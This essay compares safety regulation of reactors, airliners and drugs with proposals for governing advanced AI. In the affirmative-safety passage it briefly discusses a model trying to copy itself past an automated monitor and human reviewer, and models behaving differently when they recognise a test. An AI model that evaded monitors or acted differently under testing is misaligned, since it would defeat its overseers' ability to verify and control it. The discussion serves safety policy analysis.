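In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radiation escaped. According to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), the recommendations of the presidential commission that investigated the accident led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write safety goals.

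The NRC issued the final version of its safety goals in 1986. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, 1986). A neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and a similar 0.1% limit applies to cancer. Accidents of all kinds then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans each year, so the limit on prompt deaths works out at 5 in 10 million a year. Many in the industry had argued for 1%.

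Because deaths among neighbours are hard to calculate, the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark, a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The policy statement guided the NRC's decisions about which rules and improvements were worth making, but it was not a regulation. Writers on AI sometimes describe the NRC's figures as legal requirements. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), for example, says that plants "must" keep within them.

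The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At the benchmark rate, about two cores should have been damaged in that time. The best-known accidents damaged five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima. If the five were independent, the chance of five or more at the benchmark rate would be only about 5%. But the three at Fukushima had a shared cause. If they count as one event, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is 32%. American reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which fits the benchmark but would also fit a rate several times worse.

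American regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design. At low power, its reaction sped up as cooling water turned to steam, and it lacked a full containment building. The reactor exploded during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until the diesel generators started. At Fukushima, the evacuation caused most of the deaths. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, and limits on radiation deaths do not cover these.

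This record gives some support to both sides of the argument about superintelligence. Regulators approved plants before they ran, and in that sense safety came first. But Verma and Williams attribute the safe operation of today's designs partly to decades of "extensive trial and error", and trace many of the rules to past accidents. Much of the protection was add-on safety, and the industry could learn this way because after each accident, however serious, people could still change the next plant.

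### Did licensing make nuclear power too expensive?

Some critics say strict prior approval stalled nuclear power, which is much safer than coal. By widely used estimates, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaced coal would save about 200 lives annually. The coal figure comes from European studies, and modern coal plants with good filters do less harm.

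It is harder to say how much licensing contributed to the stall. According to an old NRC brochure, about 100 American plants started the licensing process and never completed it, "for various reasons". Under the two-step process, regulators approved construction on the basis of a preliminary design. This left some safety issues open until the end of licensing, according to Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*. A new requirement could then force builders to tear out finished work, and there were many new requirements after Three Mile Island.

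The other side points to project management, interest rates and demand. A debt of $1 billion grows to $1.28 billion after five years at 5%, but to $2.59 billion after ten years at 10%. American interest rates reached double figures around 1980, when many plants were half built. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and much more slowly afterwards, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before Three Mile Island. The causes also compound one another, since a regulatory delay costs far more when interest rates are high.

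Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia offer a partial test of prior approval, because they received a combined licence to build and operate in 2012, before the main construction began. Their owners expected to pay about $14 billion and finish by 2017, but the reactors cost more than $30 billion and were finished in 2024. The builders had started with incomplete detailed designs and had to redo faulty work, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt. Licensing the reactors first did not prevent these problems. South Korea, which also licenses reactors in advance, reported falling costs as it built the same designs repeatedly. The evidence against changing requirements during construction therefore seems stronger than the evidence against prior approval.

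In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. He also told the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. A companion order created a way for the Department of Energy to authorise some test reactors itself. Under these orders, companies still need approval to run a commercial reactor.

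### Affirmative safety

In a review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz found the literature on domestic safety rules for AI "quite optimistic" about borrowing from established industries. Wasil and colleagues make one of the more detailed proposals, which they call affirmative safety. A regulator would list the main dangers and set an acceptable risk for each, and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. Example limits include 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control.

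Wasil and colleagues offer the numbers only as illustrations, but they don't specify a unit, which a real limit would need. The NRC's benchmark applies to one reactor for one year. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each new model, and companies released 100 models a year, the total risk could reach about 1 in 1,000 a year.

They have several kinds of evidence in mind. Developers could test a model's behaviour, including with people who try to make it misbehave. They could examine its internal workings, for instance by trying to tell a deceptive model from an honest one when both give identical answers. They could also design the training process so that some properties are provable, and show that the company has good security and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that would add much to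 a safety case.

None of this evidence yields a frequency by itself. Suppose a developer drew an event tree in which the initiating event was a model attempting to copy itself to outside computers, the first safety system was an automated monitor, and the second was a human reviewer. The developer could stage attempts and count how many the monitor missed. But nobody knows how often a real attempt would occur, and that frequency could change with the next model. The two safety systems are also unlikely to fail independently, because an attempt disguised well enough to get past the monitor may well get past the reviewer too. The model would then be the shared cause of both failures, as a flood can be at a nuclear plant.

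The measured miss rate may also be wrong, because a model may behave differently when tested. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes recognise a test, whereas a diesel generator is equally reliable whether or not it is being inspected. A developer who runs *n* independent trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such trials. Automated tests could reach that number, but the result would apply only to situations like the tests. The rate is also per attempt, so a model that performed a million such tasks a day could still fail ten times a day.

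So when component failure rates are unknown, a developer can calculate limits for parts of the system but not a credible failure frequency for the whole. Regulators could still set a safety condition. They licensed reactors for years before they had such calculations, by naming specific accidents that a plant had to withstand. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, proposes something similar for AI. He argues that "safe" is too vague to prove, so regulators should name clearly unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers, and require developers to show that their systems will not do these things. He reports that companies call high-confidence statements about safety too difficult, and he replies that they chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements. His list would be easier to enforce than a probability,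 but it would protect only against dangers that somebody had thought to include, much as Fukushima's seawall was too low for the wave that hit it.

### Russell's limit on extinction risk

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell takes one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports a version from Munich in which the meltdown figure is one in a million. Both meltdown figures are much stricter than the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000, although designers of some recent reactors calculate frequencies below one in a million.

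Russell's figures for the gap between his limit and current estimates also vary. In the 2025 article, he says AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he said 10 to 50 million times. The higher range fits his limit better, since a 10% risk is 10 million times one in 100 million. However, this compares an annual limit for reactors with company leaders' guesses about the total risk from AI.

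The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose the world's 400 or so reactors only just met the NRC's benchmark, and one meltdown in ten killed 4,000 people, the toll that Russell gives for Chernobyl in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. Meltdowns would then kill an average of 16 people a year. For a technology that might kill all 8 billion people at once, the same average corresponds to an annual extinction risk of one in 500 million, which is within Russell's range. Counting the future people who would never be born would make the limit stricter.

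The number is therefore defensible as a standard for how safe superintelligence should be, but it is hard to use as a test because the failure rates are missing. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, and argues that "AI" is too imprecise to serve as the hazard. A regulator who adopted Russell's limit would first have to decide which systems and which failures it covered.

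### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make developers pay for risk even if nobody could measure it well. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying three features of nuclear law to events in which a frontier model causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would be exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer alone. It would also be capped, to keep premiums affordable. Developers would have to carry insurance because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and the companies that most underestimate the danger may get ahead.

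Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and one of them requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. Once, when a utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

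Insurers have too few past catastrophes to price such risks from claims data, so Trout says they would have to model the causes. They would then lack the same failure rates that a regulator lacks. They could still charge more when they were unsure, which would reward a developer for making its systems easier to understand. The cap is a more serious limitation. Trout suggests that raising it far above about $200 billion would not make developers more careful, but Russell puts the cost of Chernobyl at roughly $1 trillion in today's dollars. Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, and Trout limits the paper to losses that insurers could cover.

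Nuclear power went ahead in the United States before private insurers would fully cover its risks. In the 1950s they would provide only about $60 million of cover per plant, far less than a severe accident might cost. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money in addition to the private insurance. Compulsory insurance would hold back a dangerous AI system only if the government refused to give its developer similar protection.

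## Aircraft

American power companies needed a federal licence to start their first commercial reactors. But for more than twenty years after the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell seats in it without federal permission. Regulators now approve every new type of airliner before it carries passengers, but they learned much of what to require by studying crashes.

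### Flying before the rules

Early flying was deadly. The US Post Office began flying mail with its own pilots in 1918, mostly in war-surplus aircraft that had no radios or instruments. Of its first 40 pilots, three died in crashes in 1919 and nine more in 1920, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008).

Companies that hoped to make money from flying pressed for federal safety standards. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, an account by today's US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Act required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. The first regulations appeared on 31 December 1926. Owners and pilots who applied for licences by May 1927 could keep flying as before until July, so the industry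 did not have to stop while the government checked it.

Britain acted sooner, requiring airworthiness certificates for passenger aircraft from 1919, the year its regular airline services began, but the certificates did little to make those first services safe. *One Accident*, a newspaper item on an Air Ministry report, gives a rate of one accident with deaths or injuries for every 357,000 miles flown up to the end of 1924. Over the next five years, the distance per accident rose to 1,279,000 miles.

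Time magazine calculated from American accident figures for late 1929 that someone who flew 10,000 miles a year could expect to die in a crash in the 106th year on scheduled airlines, or in the 37th year on sightseeing trips and other casual flights. At the average risk for 2021–2025, someone who covered the same distance in ten flights a year could expect to fly for more than 800,000 years before dying in a crash.

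Some of the early improvement came from practice and equipment. In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' mail contracts and gave the routes to the Army. His advisers thought the Army could take over in as little as a week, but its pilots flew obsolete aircraft and had little experience flying in darkness or bad weather. Baltazar's *Airmail Comes of Age* counts 66 crashes and 12 deaths before the airlines got the mail back.

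The aviation industry went through another round of learning with jets. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* reports that jet airliners had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016. It counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, gives four for the same year, partly because ICAO counts only scheduled flights. Both bodies report more deaths in 2025 than in 2024, mainly because of the Air India crash in June.

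People disagree about why flying has become safer. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes a more than 1,000-fold improvement in the United States since 1959 and attributes much of it to increasingly strict regulation. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* emphasizes the new technology that came with each generation of aircraft. The totals don't show how much each factor contributed, because better aircraft, stricter rules and the lessons of earlier crashes all arrived together.

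Crash investigations inform later aircraft designs. Under an international convention, the country where an accident happens must investigate it and report the findings, so that airlines in other countries can learn from it. But IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19% in Africa.

### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner. It flew much higher than propeller airliners, in air too thin to breathe, so pumps kept the cabin at a higher pressure than the air outside. The cabin's metal skin stretched a little on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Repeated stretching can crack metal at a load it would easily bear once, a process engineers call fatigue.

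De Havilland knew about fatigue. It intended the Comet's cabin to last 10,000 flights, and it put a section of the front fuselage through 16,000 cycles of pressure. It finished this test only in September 1953, more than a year after the Comet entered service, so the British authorities had certified the aircraft without it. The result satisfied de Havilland that the cabin would not fail from fatigue.

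On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, withdrew its Comets while engineers modified them against every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody yet knew why the aircraft had crashed. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people. The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate.

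The investigators worked on the wreckage and on a surviving aircraft at the same time. Salvage crews used underwater television cameras, for the first time according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, and had raised 70% of the Elba aircraft by the end of August. Government engineers at Farnborough enclosed the fuselage of a third Comet in a tank holding 200,000 gallons of water, then pumped more water into the cabin and released it to imitate the pressure changes of a flight. They used water because, unlike air, it hardly expands when its container bursts, so a crack would leave the rest of the cabin intact to examine. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights. It failed at a corner of an escape hatch window after 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

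A correspondent in IMechE's *Readers letters*, published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, explains why de Havilland's test section lasted so much longer. Before the fatigue test, the company had used the same section to check the cabin's strength at about twice normal pressure. This permanently stretched the metal around the windows and other openings, where stress was highest. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal compressed the stretched areas, which helped them resist cracking. The strength test had accidentally protected the section against fatigue, and the Comets that carried passengers had never had such treatment.

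Afterwards, manufacturers had to provide two complete structures for each new design, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests, according to the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering accidents. Designers also relied less on predicting when a part would crack. They increasingly built structures that could carry the load with one part broken, long enough for an inspector to find the damage.

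The Comet is a good example of add-on safety, since engineers changed their methods only after 56 people had died in the two crashes. The decisive experiment was to put a production Comet in a tank. Farnborough could have done this in 1952, but no one saw a reason to until after the crashes.

### One in a billion

Modern rules for large airliners require any catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

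The number comes from accident records. Regulators started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million flight hours. Then they assumed that an airliner might have about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. Nobody could have done this calculation in 1903, because there was no accident rate to start from.

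No manufacturer can demonstrate such a rate by flying. If failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The probability equals 5% when *λn* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, as for the AI tests described earlier. Lowering the bound to one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that long, and a single failure in that time would raise the bound above one in a billion.

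The jet airliners in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) have flown a total of 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Even if they had all been the same model and had never suffered the failure in question, the record would still be too short.

Software makes matters worse. A mistake is there from the start and causes a failure when a particular input triggers it, whereas a pump wears out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a program that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

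Testing can still take far too long if testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with results from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, but on fewer than one in a thousand after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once they removed 23. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

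Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions failed independently, each with a probability of one in 100,000, both would fail together only once in 10 billion times. However, different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. They make an exception for programs that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly. A program that received one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. Flight controls don't fit this exception because they handle ten or more inputs every second.

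Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". This limit applies to learning from experience as much as to testing before release. People learn quickly from a technology that fails often, but once failures are rare, years of good service can't show whether a system meets its target or is a hundred times worse.

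### What certification relies on instead

Manufacturers mostly calculate how likely mechanical and electrical systems are to fail. Component failure rates are high enough to measure, and manufacturers combine them much as nuclear engineers do. The result holds only if backup systems fail independently, so designers run cables and hydraulic pipes along different routes to make a burst engine less likely to cut them all.

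Regulators don't assign a failure rate to the software but accept a standard called DO-178C, which specifies how developers must work. For the most critical programs it has 71 objectives. Developers have to trace the code back to written requirements, have other people check much of the work, and run tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Nobody has proved that a program written this way will fail less than once in a billion hours. The main reason for confidence is that airliners have flown for decades with software written to this standard and its predecessors. An AI developer could not follow the standard for a large model, since nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

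Approval is also provisional. Manufacturers must report dangerous faults that appear in service, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet. An airliner must meet demanding safety requirements before its first commercial flight, but part of the evidence that it is safe will come from flying passengers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Prior approval failed badly with the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its predecessors had been flying since the 1960s, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, and the FAA concentrated on what had changed. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

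Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The final version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's engineers had considered unwanted activation but did not class it as catastrophic, because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor.

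The FAA had too few specialists to examine everything itself and delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Pilots were unaware of the system because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet. When the MAX returned to service, MCAS compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly.

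The one-in-a-billion rule did not prevent this because it applies only to failures rated as catastrophic, and this one was wrongly rated as less severe. A company selling an aircraft benefits from a milder rating, so the regulator needs enough expertise to make its own assessment. As with the Comet, a second crash followed the first because the people in charge let the aircraft fly before they had corrected the fault.

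### The turbojet argument and iterative deployment

Yann LeCun thinks this history is evidence against the precondition claim. In May 2024 the head of a safety team at OpenAI resigned, saying that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that this was like demanding in 1925 that people work out how to control aircraft carrying hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented. In his view, long and careful refinement made it safe to cross the world on two engines, without any special recipe for safety.

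LeCun argues that safety is a property of a particular design. Engineers make a turbojet safe by finding out which blades crack and which bearings overheat, which they can't do until those parts exist. Nobody has a design for superintelligence, so in his view people who demand proof that it is safe are asking for work that nobody can yet do. He expects machines to become smarter gradually, with engineers correcting their faults along the way.

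The Comet supports him to some extent, because nobody in 1925 could have specified the right fatigue test for its cabin. But much of the turbojet's refinement happened before anyone flew with it. Frank Whittle's first engine raced out of control on its test bench in 1937, four years before a British jet flew. Manufacturers still fire birds into new engines and blow off a fan blade at full speed to check that the casing holds the fragments. So the turbojet shows that engineers have to build and run a machine to make it safe, but not that they have to sell it first.

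OpenAI also argues for learning from release, which it calls iterative deployment. *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*, published in March 2025, describes how the company's thinking changed. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months, partly as practice for the moment when someone would build a machine as capable as a person. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Release reveals misuse that the company's testers did not think of, and it gives people and institutions time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak.

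Aviation could learn from accidents because each one did limited harm. The worst, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people when two jumbo jets collided. According to Boeing, commercial jets had 645 fatal accidents between 1959 and 2025, which killed an average of about 49 people each, including people on the ground. In the terms used earlier for Tegmark's argument, *n* was 645 and *h* was about 49 deaths. The total of nearly 32,000 deaths is terrible, but small compared with the benefit of a billion flights.

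Learning from crashes also required people who survived to investigate them. After the Comet crashes, investigators raised wreckage and tested a spare aircraft, and the government could ground the rest. An irreversible failure of superintelligence would allow none of this. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined the rules for experimental aircraft for lessons on the internal deployment of AI. They gave more attention to dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides, which they considered closer to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

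Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that AI failures have so far been limited too, and are often easier to study than a plane crash. A developer can record what a model did, rerun it under the same conditions, and update every copy it hosts within hours. If each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, dangerous tendencies should appear first in systems too weak to do irreparable harm. Holding back releases would then also be risky, because people would eventually face a much more powerful system without experience of the ones in between.

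The answer depends on how much the lessons from one generation apply to the next. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard academic, accepts that developers can learn about stronger models from current ones if the stronger ones are largely scaled-up versions. But it points out that aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold, while AI might go from "bicycles" to "spaceships" in ten. Airlines could also track a single outcome, whether the aircraft landed safely, whereas a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence. When the Comet entered service, airlines had flown pressurised propeller aircraft for more than a decade, but that experience had not prepared de Havilland for the move to jets.

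## Medicines

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must test it on people and persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Advocates of stricter AI regulation cite this system more than any other, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), and the White House made the same comparison in 2026. Drugs are the clearest case of a society demanding proof before sale, but people took medicines for thousands of years before any government asked for such proof, and Congress made it a general requirement only after a disaster.

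### From snake oil to the 1962 amendments

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 mostly regulated labels. A manufacturer who labelled a drug truthfully could sell it without testing it. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Clark Stanley, who paid a $20 fine after government chemists tested his "snake oil" in 1916 and found mainly mineral oil. He had been selling it for more than twenty years.

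In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but not its toxicity, then shipped it across the country. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

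A few simple experiments on animals would have revealed the danger, but the law did not require any. The FDA could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. They and local officials retrieved 234 of the 240 gallons, and the other six had caused all the deaths.

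According to the FDA, a bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stalled in Congress for five years. Congress passed it after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Manufacturers now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object.

Thalidomide tested this rule. The sedative, which many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries approved it. When the American licensee, Merrell, applied to the FDA in 1960, the application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined. She was one of seven full-time reviewers, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), and a drug could go on sale by default if the reviewers missed the 60-day deadline. At the deadline, Kelsey asked Merrell for better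 evidence because it had not shown that thalidomide was safe, though she did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe.

Kelsey continued to ask questions while Merrell pressed for approval. About a year later, according to the FDA, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were affected.

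Kelsey knew of reports of nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for a long time, but she had not predicted the birth defects. The rule protected Americans from a danger that nobody at the FDA had thought of, because it required Merrell to show that the drug was safe rather than requiring the agency to show harm. A list of specific forbidden outcomes, like the one Russell proposes for AI, would probably not have included limb defects. But the rule's success also depended on other countries selling the drug first. If they had all waited, Merrell might eventually have resolved the concern about nerve damage and won approval, and the first affected babies would have been born afterward.

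Even in the United States, about 17 babies were born with defects. Some of the mothers got the drug abroad, and others took samples that Merrell had given to doctors as an "investigational" drug. Clarke says companies routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients. The 1938 Act applied at the point of sale, so it did little to protect people who took a drug before it went on sale. A condition on the release of an AI model similarly does little to protect people from harm the model causes before release.

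The scandal revived a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had begun his hearings with complaints about drug prices and marketing. The 1962 amendments ended approval by default, so companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug. They also had to report side effects, obtain the consent of people in trials, and prove by controlled trials that a drug worked. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so this last requirement would not have stopped it. Critics later blamed the requirement for keeping useful drugs from patients.

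### What a trial can detect

A company tests a new drug on animals before applying to test it on people. The FDA then has 30 days to block the first trial. Trials proceed in phases. The phase sizes and lengths below come from the FDA's *Step 3*. The success rates, for 2014–2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses a commercial database.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share that succeed |
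|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and immediate side effects | 47% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and further side effects | 28% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Establish benefit and find less common side effects | 55% |
| Application for approval | None | Usually up to a year | Weigh the evidence | 92% |

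Multiplying the four rates gives about 6.7%, so roughly one drug in 15 that enters Phase 1 reaches the market. The FDA's page gives 70%, 33% and 25–30% for the three phases. These are probably older figures for the share of drugs entering Phase 1 that are left after each phase, which would explain why the last one is so far below Norstella's.

Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found that since the 1960s between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials have failed. They attribute 77% of failures to biological causes, such as toxicity or lack of effect. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, so they have an interest in showing that such experiments are poor predictors. But it is widely accepted that most drugs that look promising in animals fail in people.

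Trials are much better at finding common side effects than rare ones. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. Each has a 0.9999 chance of escaping, so the chance that all of them escape is

0.9999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.74

The company therefore has about a three in four chance of seeing no cases. If half of the 3,000 are taking a placebo, that chance rises to 86%. If the FDA approves the drug and two million people take it, about 200 will develop liver failure.

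The 3/*n* rule from the aircraft calculation also applies here. A trial of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000, as BMJ (2017) explains. For a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000, the trial would need about 30,000 people, which is rarely practical. On Biostatistics (2017), a statistics blog, reports that the FDA suggested a company test its new antibiotic on about 9,000 patients to rule out serious liver injury at a rate of 1 in 3,000. The post considers this infeasible for a drug of that kind.

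Some harm also takes years to appear. For drugs intended for long-term use, an international guideline asks companies to follow only 300 patients for six months or 100 for a year. Critics quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, want at least 1,000 to 1,500 patients.

The FDA accepts that some risks will become apparent only once thousands or millions of people use a drug, according to 2005 guidance quoted by INHN, a network of historians of psychiatric drugs. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects after approval, and it can order new warnings or take a drug off the market.

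Doctors are most likely to notice harm when it is unusual, as thalidomide's was. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. These are common in older patients, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a long trial revealed the risk. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

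### Deaths from waiting

A patient can also die because a good drug arrives late. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to the amendments. He found little sign that the drugs introduced after 1962 were better. He calculated that, overall, the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions would have.

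One reply is that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. Henry Grabowski and two colleagues estimated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain, whose rules were looser. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States without the stricter rules, American regulation roughly doubled the decline. Another reply is that Peltzman's count included drugs that did not work. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review the effectiveness of the drugs it had let through since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

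In the 1970s William Wardell, a pharmacologist, called the delay the "drug lag". He estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was later found to damage patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Wardell's estimate may still have been right, but critics of the drug lag should count the harmful drugs that Americans avoided as well as the good ones they got late.

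In 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that delays in drug approval led to between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade, while the FDA's extra caution compared with foreign regulators saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. His range for deaths from delay is very wide, and the number of lives saved is even harder to measure, because nobody knows which dangerous drugs companies would have sold under looser rules.

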